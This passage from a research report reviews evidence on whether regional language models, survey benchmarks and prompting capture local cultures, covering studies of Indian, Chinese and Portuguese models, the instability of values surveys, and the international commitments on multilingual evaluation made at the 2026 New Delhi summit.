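All twelve models did better on the American questions, but there were only 20 and they may have been easier. Comparing a model with its parent avoids that problem. With 46 Indian questions, a change of two or three points is about one question, so Aryabhatta's gain and Sarvam-M's loss mean little. Gajendra's loss is much larger. None of the four learned a noticeable amount about India from its extra training.

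On Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35% when the scenario named only the country, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from, scored 61%. In one scenario, a guest at an Indian dinner passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral identified the mistake, but Sarvam-M did not. There were only 29 Indian scenarios, but Sarvam-M did slightly better than Mistral on the American ones, so its low Indian score wasn't just a result of becoming worse at this kind of question.

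Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance for both countries, even when the scenario stated the custom outright. A model that can't apply a rule written in the question is weak in general, so its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of India.

The comparison with the parent models has another weakness. Developers often adapt a global model before its post-training, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the finished versions of their parents. Some of the losses may therefore reflect less thorough general post-training by the Indian teams rather than Indian data.

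### What 115 Indian writers got

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write four short texts each: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite festival, one about a favourite public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. One group wrote without help. The others could accept or reject suggestions as they typed. These suggestions came from GPT-4o, from Sarvam-M, or from Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

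The researchers then used software to measure how closely the texts resembled those of the people who had written without help. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the instructed Sarvam-M. These differences are very small, and the two Sarvam-M figures are statistically indistinguishable.

The suggestions themselves differed a little more. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, an American Fourth of July tradition.

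Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all of its first suggestions Indian dishes. But it still described them in an outsider's tone, like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite".

### Why local development changed so little

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Nearly all the Indian models learned to follow instructions from examples that were few or translated from English. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated examples and added only small amounts of original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. Translated examples add little local knowledge. The parent models had also already learned from a vast amount of mostly Western text, which a small set of Hindi examples is unlikely to outweigh.

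This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Krutrim-2 doesn't fit it easily, because Agarwal and colleagues believe an Indian company trained the model from scratch, and it still leaned towards the United States. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one on original Indian text and the other on the same amount of translated text.

Nguyen and Ahmad had a similar result with AceGPT, an Arabic model adapted from a global one. It gave too few usable answers to be placed properly on the values map, and even a lenient estimate put it no closer to Arab countries. They suspect the method more than the data, because the method reduces a culture to ten questions in English and two coordinates. They may be right about the map, but its limits can't explain the Indian results on etiquette or the barbecue example.

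Even models that companies train from scratch can be trained in the same way. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. On the other questionnaire, they found no difference between the two groups of models.

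Companies keep most of their training data secret, so Haslett and colleagues can only suggest why Chinese models lean towards American values. One possible reason is that much of the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. In addition, developers everywhere train models to avoid harm, which the American respondents valued very highly and the Chinese respondents only moderately. A Chinese company that follows the standard method could therefore unintentionally produce a model with rather American values, even though China officially requires models to promote socialist values.

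Local developers may not represent their own country very well either. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one standard questionnaire, groups within a country, such as those defined by age, region or ethnicity, differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the countries differed from one another (0.354). When regional models were told to answer as members of a particular community, their answers moved closer to that community's, but a small random sample of its members was closer still.

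### Studies in which origin does matter

Other researchers have found clear differences between Chinese and Western models. In a short workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models put "Autonomy" first while Chinese models favour "Harmony". They attribute this to pretraining followed by feedback from human raters, and recommend that countries develop locally aligned models. *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* reports a similar contrast in delicate social situations, where GPT-4 and Claude were more direct and individualist than DeepSeek and Qwen.

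In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to two versions each of ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Each chatbot largely reflected the norms, values and ways of thinking of the country it came from.

These results conflict with Haslett and colleagues' less than they seem to, because a model can differ from foreign models without resembling people in its own country. Suppose that on a scale of 0 to 100 for valuing harmony, Chinese people average 80 and Americans 30, while a Chinese model scores 40 and an American model 25. The Chinese model scores higher than the American one, which fits what Kan and colleagues found. But its score is 10 points from the American average and 40 from the Chinese average, as Haslett and colleagues would expect. A gap between two models is therefore poor evidence that either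 fits its own country.

The type of question may also matter. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a comparison in which Chinese and American models each showed some of their home country's values, and notes that simple questions might miss differences that open-ended answers reveal. That could explain some of the weak survey results, but not why Tan and colleagues found differences with multiple-choice questions.

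A study that tests an American model in English and a Chinese one in Chinese could mistake an effect of language for an effect of origin. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's answers were more typical of East Asians when it was prompted in Chinese than in English, with more emphasis on relationships and context. According to MIT Sloan, the answers of Baidu's ERNIE also changed with the language of the prompt.

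In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's origin from that of the prompt language by testing GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, along with an American and a Chinese image generator, in both English and Chinese. They used eight tasks on which psychologists have compared East Asians and Americans, and repeated each one 100 times for every pairing of model and language.

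The Chinese and American models differed in the way people do on only seven of the tasks' 18 measures. ERNIE mentioned more objects when describing a picture, which fits East Asian results. But GPT-4o was more likely to pair a seagull with the sky than with a dog, which is the typical East Asian choice. Even some of the seven matches are doubtful. ERNIE used more words for calm feelings when describing an ideal state, as Chinese people do, but it also used far more words for excitement, which is supposed to be the American habit, so it was probably just more effusive.

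The results from Tan and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues are still hard to reconcile. Tan and colleagues tested older models, so Chinese and American models may have grown more alike since then, or the answer may depend on which traits researchers measure.

### Local knowledge is a better prospect

Where a model is built seems to affect what it knows more than it affects its values. *Camellia* (2025) tests whether models choose names, foods and similar items that suit a cultural setting. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, probably because of better access to local text, although Alibaba doesn't publish its training data. Guo and colleagues' scores fit that explanation, since a smaller Qwen model started ahead of its rivals only in Chinese.

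Zhang and colleagues examined whether about 80 models answered local questions better in the local language than in English. Chinese models had a larger advantage in Chinese than other models did (1.07 against 0.28, in log-odds). The two models from the Emirates had an advantage of 0.82 in Arabic, while other models were slightly better in English. But each figure compares a model's answers in the local language with its own answers in English, so a model with poor English would also score well, and the figures don't measure whether an Emirati model knows more about Arab life than GPT-5.4 does.

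The same study included five models, each adapted by its developers to a single language. All five answered local questions better in that language than in English, and adaptation had narrowed the general disadvantage each had outside English. It improved knowledge of the culture only in some cases. After correction for language skill, the two Greek models and the Polish one still had a larger local-language advantage than general models, but the Persian and Arabic ones had a slightly smaller one.

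Locally built models don't necessarily know the local culture better either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) used 787 questions in six languages and found that they didn't consistently beat foreign models. EXAONE 3.5, from the South Korean company LG, scored 75% in Korean but 85% in French. The French questions may have been easier, but a strong home advantage should still have been more visible in the scores.

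The results suggest that developers are most likely to improve a regional model's knowledge of local life by training it from the start on a large amount of original local text. A small model further trained on translated examples may handle the language better than the model it was built from but have no more knowledge of the people who speak it. Developers would have to address values separately, and so far no regional model in these studies has clearly matched the values of its population.

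### Does a cultural match help people work?

For many users, whether a model helps them matters more than whether it shares their values. Tan and colleagues ran an experiment in which people solved creative problems with a chatbot from their own culture or from another. People working with a chatbot from their own culture came up with more useful ideas, though not more original ones. They benefited on local tasks but not on global ones. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to psychological flow, or absorption in what one is doing. A field study that used reports from employees and their supervisors had the same results.

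This is some of the best evidence for locally developed models, because it measures people's work instead of the views a model expresses. It doesn't show that shared values caused the improvement. Someone planning a promotion for Chinese New Year might benefit from a model that can identify unlucky gifts, however it answers questions about autonomy. Better Chinese could also make the work easier.

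Indian writers gained much less from Sarvam-M. The two studies measured different things, since a text can be useful without resembling what its author would have written alone. The models also have very different origins, as Baidu trained ErnieBot on an enormous amount of Chinese text, while Sarvam-M is an adapted French model. Using a model from a company in one's own country may do little if the training data came from somewhere else.

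### Control, cost and security

Control is one good reason for a country to develop its own model, even if that model is no better at local culture. A government that depends on a foreign company's model can lose access to it or find that an update has changed its behaviour. A government with its own model can avoid both problems, but it also gains more power to decide what counts as the national culture.

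Security is another reason to build models locally. A hospital may want to keep patients' records on computers inside the country, but it can do that by running a foreign open-weight model on its own machines. That model could be secure and still approve of behavior that is considered rude locally, such as passing the salt with the left hand.

Haslett and colleagues point out that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Adapting an existing model costs far less, and a small one is also cheap to run, but in India this approach brought almost no cultural benefit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want developers to test how well today's small models reflect local culture before spending heavily on larger versions. A ministry that adapts a foreign model may get the control and privacy it wants at a modest price. If it also wants the model to know Indian customs, such as dining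 etiquette, it will have to budget separately for original Indian text and for Indians to check the results.

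## Can tests show that a model is culturally aligned?

All four views rely on test results. Supporters of language coverage cite rising scores on local facts, supporters of prompting cite shorter distances on the values map, and supporters of local data cite better ratings from native speakers. Critics of the goal cite, for example, results showing that models enforce custom more strictly in Asian settings. A test result is poor evidence of success or failure if it depends more on how researchers ask the questions than on the model.

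A test is unreliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives different results. A reliable test can still be invalid if it consistently measures the wrong thing. For example, a model might give the same survey answer a hundred times and still write a culturally inappropriate letter to a Jordanian landlord.

### Three assumptions behind the surveys

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that most survey studies make without checking:

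- Stability: a model's answers stay much the same when only the format of the question changes.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few topics will match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people of a named culture would.

Researchers tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of that generation gave stable answers to 180 opinion questions, such as how important religion is in one's life. Each question had four possible answers. The researchers reversed the numbering of the answers, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries. Changing a question's format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between two countries.

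Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the versions. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating strongly changed preferences between long-term and short-term tones but hardly affected those on power distance. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had only small effects. Some of the other changes were less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest, since a hiring manager and a job applicant may have good reasons to prefer different letters.

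The test of extrapolability checked whether results on some cultural dimensions predict results on the others. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, and a program grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two of the six scores matched the groups based on all six little better than chance, and the same was true of the human data. The six scores measure largely separate things, so researchers who find a model "Western" on individualism can't assume it is Western on the other five, just as they couldn't for a person.

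In the test of steerability, models were prompted to answer as a typical person from a given country. Their answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Tuning the prompts with DSPy, the software that Eren and colleagues later used, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a culture than a prompted model.

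The comparison may be unfair to the models, because each human point appears to summarise a whole country, while a model has to choose one option per question. Suppose two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale. They are 0.2 apart, but a citizen of the first country who answers 2 is 0.4 from the national average. By this standard, many citizens would be further from their own country's average than the other country is.

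### How GPT-4o ranked human lives, and then didn't

Their clearest experiment concerns a claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that attracted a lot of attention. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The paper's method required the model to choose between two outcomes each time.

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar choices, such as saving one person from the first country or one from the second. They paired each of the 11 countries from the earlier study with every other, presented each pair in both orders and ran everything three times, for a total of 330 questions per format. In one format, the model answered on a four-point scale from strongly preferring the first option to strongly preferring the second. The other format added a midpoint, "No preference".

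On a four-point answer scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries tied at exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the forced choice rather than to a deep bias. That is plausible, but a model that has learned to call all lives equal could still lean one way when it has to choose, and some uses of AI require a choice. The experiment doesn't show which format better predicts what the model would do in those cases, but it does show that researchers could reach very different conclusions about GPT-4o's values depending on the format they pick.

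They recommend that researchers register their design before collecting results, as many social scientists do, and have others try to overturn the findings. They also say their work doesn't mean such tests are fundamentally invalid. *GYROval* (2026) goes further and concludes that a model's cultural values are a measurable property. Its test has 224 items, one for every combination of seven themes, four kinds of decision and eight aspects of values, and 11 of its 20 models answered the same items in two languages. A long, varied test should give steadier results than ten questions, because the quirks of individual items partly cancel out. But GYROval uses the two axes of the values map, so it covers only part of what people disagree about.

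### Open questions in place of fixed choices

People who ask a chatbot for advice don't give it four numbered options. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared four ways of asking the same thing, using Hofstede's questionnaire and the ten questions behind the values map:

- the survey's own options;
- the same options in reverse order;
- an open question with the instruction to take a clear stance;
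- an open question with an invitation to answer freely.

Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered questions as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. In one example, answering as a man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. Asked an open-ended question, it replied that spirituality can be personal but isn't a universal necessity.

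GPT-4o also converted the open answers into survey options. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions by hand and agreed with about 96%. A model got full credit on a question for matching the survey answer and partial credit for coming close. Averaging the published scores of the five models gives these figures for the ten questions in English:

| Match with the survey, out of 100 | Survey options | Reversed options | Open, clear stance | Open, free |
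|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| All three | 67 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better when they can answer freely. They stress that the survey's own format gave the best match in only 13% to 33% of cases, depending on the language and the scoring. But with four formats, each would come first about 25% of the time by chance. Free answers scored an average of three points higher, on a test where a single question is worth ten points. The open versions also changed the content of the questions, replacing "How justifiable is abortion?" with the much stronger claim that abortion is always justifiable.

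The evidence of instability is stronger. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4's match with the United States from 74 to 49 and raised Mistral's match with Bangladesh from 57 to 76. The rises and falls almost cancel out across all models, so the format affects a comparison between two models much more than it affects the overall average.

The Bengali results on the ten questions are unusable because, in the published table, the scores for three of the four formats repeat the English scores for Bangladesh, moved one column to the right. The results on Hofstede's questionnaire don't have this problem. On that questionnaire, the open formats did poorly in Bengali, with vague answers and often negative correlations. Open questions test both how well a model writes the language and what it knows about the culture.

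### Six design choices that flatten a culture

Better wording can't rescue a test that has the wrong idea of culture. In their review of 20 tests, AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six design choices that make cultures look simpler than they are. They mark which tests have each fault, in a table that actually lists 21:

| Design choice | Why it is a problem | Tests marked |
|---|---|---|
| Taking material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia | Over-represents Western, urban, male and online people | 20 |
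| Letting a few annotators stand for a group | Hides differences of class, generation and religion | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | Removes the story and the reasons | 7 |
| Treating a country as a culture | Hides minorities and people who live abroad | 6 |
| Treating the majority's answer as correct | Turns disagreement into error | 6 |
| Removing the context | Leaves out the history, tone and power relations behind a custom | 4 |

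The counts are rough. The table does not mark NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although NormAd covers the etiquette of 75 countries. Nor does it mark the stereotype test BBQ for lacking context, although the text criticises BBQ for this. Still, the first two faults are clearly common. The fifth is perhaps the easiest to fix. *Social Chemistry 101*, a large collection of everyday norms, already recorded people's differing reasons, but its models were trained on the most common answer.

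AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of a test, from defining the problem to judging the answers. Communities would choose the scenarios and the standards of success. Annotators would explain their choices, and where people disagree, the test would include several acceptable answers and a record of who disagrees and why. Researchers would also observe how a model behaves in a longer exchange, as an anthropologist observes people, and would combine knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias in one evaluation.

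A test like this would suit taarof much better than a multiple-choice question, but it would be slow to build and hard to turn into the ranking that developers and buyers usually want. The review includes no test of its recommendations, so it gives no evidence of how much they would change the results.

### Measuring how far people agree

Closeness to a national average can also overstate how well a model is aligned. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for every country, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model looks well aligned with any country whose average is near the middle, even though it answers much the same way for other countries.

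Anthropologists have a method that examines agreement directly. Cultural consensus theory, which dates from the 1980s, assumes that if people share a culture, their answers to a set of questions will follow a common pattern. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answers in advance, because the method estimates them from the pattern. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to models in four steps:

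1. They put the answers in a table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
2. They calculated how strongly each respondent's answers correlate with everyone else's.
3. They extracted the main pattern in these correlations. A respondent who fits it closely gets a high "competence" score, between 0 and 1.
4. They averaged the answers to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher competence.

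The consensus answer to a question is

consensus = Σ(competence × answer) / Σ competence

In an invented example, three people answer 4, 4 and 1, and their competence scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The competence-weighted consensus is (4 + 3.2 + 0.2)/2 = 3.7, which rounds to 4, while the plain average is 3. Competence here means agreement with the shared pattern, so a dissenter who knows the culture well would score low.

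The method also measures the strength of the consensus as the share of the variation in the correlations that the main pattern explains. A share near 1 means nearly everyone follows one pattern, and a low share means there is little consensus.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared ten models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. Five of the countries (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) have little ethnic diversity, and the other five (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States) have more. The researchers used six wordings per model, which gave 60 sets of answers for each country to 146 questions in 12 subject areas. They checked how often the models' consensus answer matched the respondents', and subtracted the strength of the respondents' consensus from the strength of the models'.

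| Subject (less diverse / more diverse countries) | Same consensus answer | Models' extra agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Religion | 80% / 100% | +0.18 / +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.31 / −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed with one another more than people do, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. On happiness and well-being, they did not reach the strong consensus found among people in the less diverse countries.

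These patterns are useful to a developer because they need different fixes. A model with inflated consensus needs to show more of the disagreement, while one with a false consensus needs better information. Measuring only the distance from the average would not distinguish the two.

The way the questions were asked explains some of the results, though. Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" a country would answer, which encourages every model to describe the same typical person. Sixty such descriptions will be more alike than the answers of sixty citizens. The happiness questions were about hardship, such as going without food or medicine in the past year, so a model that does badly on them may be misjudging poverty. An exact match was harder on the science questions, which used a ten-point scale, than on the corruption questions, which used a four-point one. The ten models also included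 some small, old ones, which tended to fit the human pattern worst.

### Two attempts at a better test

*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tests models with 1,500 English questions built around UNESCO's framework for cultural statistics, which sorts culture into areas such as heritage, performance and crafts. Each question has a reference answer meant to be helpful, harmless and honest. Models reply in their own words, so the test avoids the problem of fixed options.

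It also checks the replies for four cultural faults: stereotyping, treating a varied culture as uniform, being vague out of excessive caution, and applying a custom in the wrong setting. CulturePark, a model trained on cultural material, had at least one fault in 36% of its replies, compared with 55% for Qwen3 8B. These categories improve on a single score because a developer can see whether a model is too blunt or too timid.

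But hardly anyone from the cultures concerned took part. Small AI models sorted the questions and wrote extra ones, GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and a small version of Llama selected which to keep. People checked only 100 samples, and they checked the UNESCO categories, not the quality of the answers. Two categories about festivals contain 771 questions, more than half of the total, while opera and musical instruments have one question each.

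In Kashyap and colleagues' example, the question is whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings, and the preferred answer is that practices vary and that one should respect religious and personal preferences. This answer is unobjectionable, but it would hardly help a host who doesn't know whether wine will offend particular in-laws. The test therefore addresses the complaint about multiple choice but not most of AlKhamissi and colleagues' complaints.

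Portuguese researchers Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) started from local people instead. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* criticises tests that translate one set of questions for every country. BLEnD, for example, asks what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving, which they don't celebrate. Other questions, such as what Greeks do on New Year's Day, invite answers like those in a tourist brochure. Tests of famous novelists and monuments have a different weakness, because every large model has been trained on text about them.

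Under their guidelines, questions should be short, factual and answerable by anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal. They must sound natural in conversation and not name the country, as in "Who was the first king?" The answer should differ from the one a Brazilian would give, and ideally ChatGPT should answer incorrectly. Nine students wrote candidate questions, and a separate team chose 327. The researchers also made a Portuguese version of BLEnD for comparison.

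Researchers tested Gervásio, a family of models adapted to Portuguese that some of them had helped build, alongside the Llama models it came from. Each model answered once with no instruction and once after being told to assume Portuguese culture.

| Correct answers on the new test | No instruction | Told to assume Portuguese culture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 78% |
| Gervásio 70B | 40% | 61% |
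| Llama 70B | 26% | 63% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11% | 39% |
| Llama 8B | 10% | 40% |

On the version of BLEnD used, Gemini scored 55% both with and without the instruction. The new test therefore shows how a model treats a Portuguese user who doesn't mention Portugal, which the older one does not. The large Gervásio model and its parent also score 14 points apart on the new test, which Branco and colleagues present as proof that the test can be used to identify a culturally specialised model.

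The second column suggests a narrower conclusion, because Llama did slightly better than Gervásio at both sizes once the country was specified. Adaptation seems to have made Gervásio default to Portugal but added little other knowledge of the country. That default is still valuable, but a developer can achieve more with a single instruction.

The Portuguese test has obvious gaps as a test of culture in the wider sense. All the question writers were between 19 and 25, and the test still treats culture as national. Every question has one correct answer, so the test can't cover customs on which Portuguese people differ. Some of the sample questions, such as who was finance minister during the pandemic, seem to test encyclopedic knowledge more than familiarity with daily life. The test's best features are that local people wrote the questions and that the questions don't mention the country.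 Both would be easy to combine with scenarios like those used for taarof.

### Which findings hold up?

The problems with surveys make precise positions and small differences the least reliable results. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a change of tone can move a model by 2.4 units on the values map, so a model's coordinates mean little by themselves. GPT-4o's average distance of 1.57 with the country named is not meaningfully better than GPT-4's 1.65. Tests that rank models by cultural alignment, or show gains of a point or two from a new training method, need to be repeated in several formats before anyone relies on the results.

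Test results are more reliable when the effect is large. Naming Jordan in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers 3.74 units closer to Jordanians' answers, averaged over ten wordings, and noise would rarely bring them that close. Models' general lean towards secular, self-expressive values is also well supported, because Zhang and colleagues found it in replies to everyday requests as well as in survey answers. Comparisons between an adapted model and the model it was built from are fairly reliable if both answer in the same format, although Kabir and colleagues' results show that the format can favour one model over another.

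Tests of decisions may give more stable results than questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed the results of a values questionnaire by 9.3%, but changed decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. Results for the cover letters were less stable, but there the researchers changed the task and the scale as well as the wording. Experiments on people's own work, such as Tan and colleagues' study of creative problems, avoid the problem of prompt wording altogether.

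*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading any score as alignment with a specified population under specified conditions. Anyone claiming that a model is "aligned with India" would then have to specify which Indians, the language, the year of the survey and the wordings tried. Under this reading, no test could certify that a model is culturally aligned in general, but a hospital in Chennai could still test whether a model gives its Tamil-speaking patients suitable advice.

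Factual errors are the least affected by a test's format. A model that gets the Iraqi nickname for the 25,000 dinar note ("red"), the name of a local court or the rules of a funeral wrong is wrong whether the test is multiple choice or open-ended. How often models make such mistakes is less certain, because it depends on which questions the testers chose, as with *MSQA*, and how many attempts they allowed. But a single wrong answer can be enough to cause harm, as with the advice a user received in Tamil about camphor, which is poisonous.

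## What governments and companies have promised

Several of the companies whose models appear in these tests have promised to do more such testing themselves. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the promise on 19 February 2026 at an international AI summit in New Delhi, as one of two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories, none of them Chinese. Seven are international developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

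Under the first commitment, companies will publish anonymised totals on how people use AI, to help governments judge its effect on jobs and skills. Under the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies and governments will develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes this description of the second commitment from the Indian IT ministry.

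Both commitments are voluntary. The second goes beyond wider access by mentioning culture as well as language. But the ministry's description doesn't specify how many languages a company should test, what counts as a cultural context, or how well a model should perform. A company that translates an English test into Marathi and one that pays people in Maharashtra to write a new test could both say they had kept the promise.

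The Asia Group mentions one deadline, the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The deadline applies only to the data on how people use AI. Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which they describe their own practices.

### What the signatories have done since

Public follow-up on the second commitment seems limited so far. At the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations: Karya, which pays people for language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which works with courts. Such tests could measure whether a model helps a farmer in Bihar, which a general Hindi test can't.

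Researchers at two other signatories have published relevant work since February, namely Google's survey in 13 countries and Cohere's study of the culture funnel. Neither covers how well the company's main products serve people in different cultures.

In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several signatories, cited the commitments in a brief on testing, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief deals with weapons and cyberattacks, so it has little bearing on everyday matters such as taxi rides and condolence letters, but its general advice on testing is useful and stricter than anything in the ministry's description. The Forum says multilingual testing should involve more than translation, because a model can pass a test in some language and then fail when the same exchange depends on local idioms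 or norms. It wants native speakers to write the tests.

The Forum also gives a reason to be careful about using AI models to grade answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In several languages, AI graders' verdicts differed substantially from human experts', most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The exercise tested safeguards, but a company that used a model to grade its cultural tests in Telugu might have the same problem.

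### What governments have signed

The same summit produced a text for governments, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which is also non-binding. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". Governments pledge to build a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty".

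The declaration is mostly about getting AI to more people, but one of its by-products could matter for culture. The Asia Group describes a planned "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, tests and good practices. If it included tests that local people had written, a small country could use them without building its own.

Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out that the declaration does not address the fact that a handful of countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and expertise. This omission limits what a promise of local AI can mean, because a government can endorse the declaration and still have no say over how an American company trains the model its citizens use.

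Governments made an earlier promise at the United Nations. UN DESA's *Mind your language* describes how La Francophonie, a group of 93 states and governments linked by the French language, campaigned from 2023 to get linguistic diversity into the Global Digital Compact, the UN's framework on digital technology and AI. Portuguese-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups joined the campaign, and the United States supported it. It probably helped that the campaigners were asking for a principle, which is easy for a government to accept.

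### UNESCO's two texts

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It commits them to protect diversity in ways consistent with human rights law. In the chapter on culture, UNESCO encourages them to use AI to preserve their heritage, including endangered and Indigenous languages. It also encourages them to examine how translation programs and voice assistants affect the nuances of human language, since people may stop using dialects that these tools don't handle.

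So the recommendation covers how AI affects a culture as well as how well AI fits it, and few of the tests described earlier cover both. However, it is addressed to states. Most of the New Delhi signatories are based in the United States, which was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and so took no part in adopting the recommendation.

UNESCO's second text is a roadmap on languages, which it launched in November 2025 at the Second World Summit for Social Development. According to the American Translators Association, a group of experts wrote it with the help of a consultation that drew more than 100 responses from 53 countries. The consultation draft of UNESCO's *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) gives separate tasks to seven groups. These are the main ones for the three groups that matter most here:

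- Governments should consult language communities about digital services, offer their own services in several languages, pay for research on neglected languages and record which languages people can use online. They should also write regulations that require "linguistic impact assessments" of new technology.
- Companies should build tools for all languages that don't threaten "linguistic or cultural integrity", involve communities in the design and respect their decisions about data. They should also invest in systems that don't depend on written text.
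- Communities can document their languages, train members to manage data, help to design and test tools, and demand that others respect their choices. UNESCO makes all of this optional for them.

The draft doesn't explain what a linguistic impact assessment would measure. If a ministry wanted to replace a telephone helpline with a chatbot, an assessor could find out which languages and dialects callers speak, whether the chatbot understands them, and whether callers have to switch to the standard language to get an answer. With a little more work, the assessor could also check whether the chatbot addresses elderly callers politely. UNESCO lets each government decide how much to assess.

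The most demanding part of UNESCO's roadmap is data sovereignty, which would let communities decide how others collect, store and use their linguistic and cultural data. UNESCO also wants companies to promote open licences, which let anyone reuse data, and the two aims can conflict. A community that publishes recordings of its elders under an open licence can't easily stop a company from training a voice assistant on them later. UNESCO responds that companies should pay special attention to groups, such as Indigenous peoples, that choose different strategies "for and against open data". The coalition convened by the Gates Foundation also plans to share data under open licences, so it will face the same choice between open access and community control.

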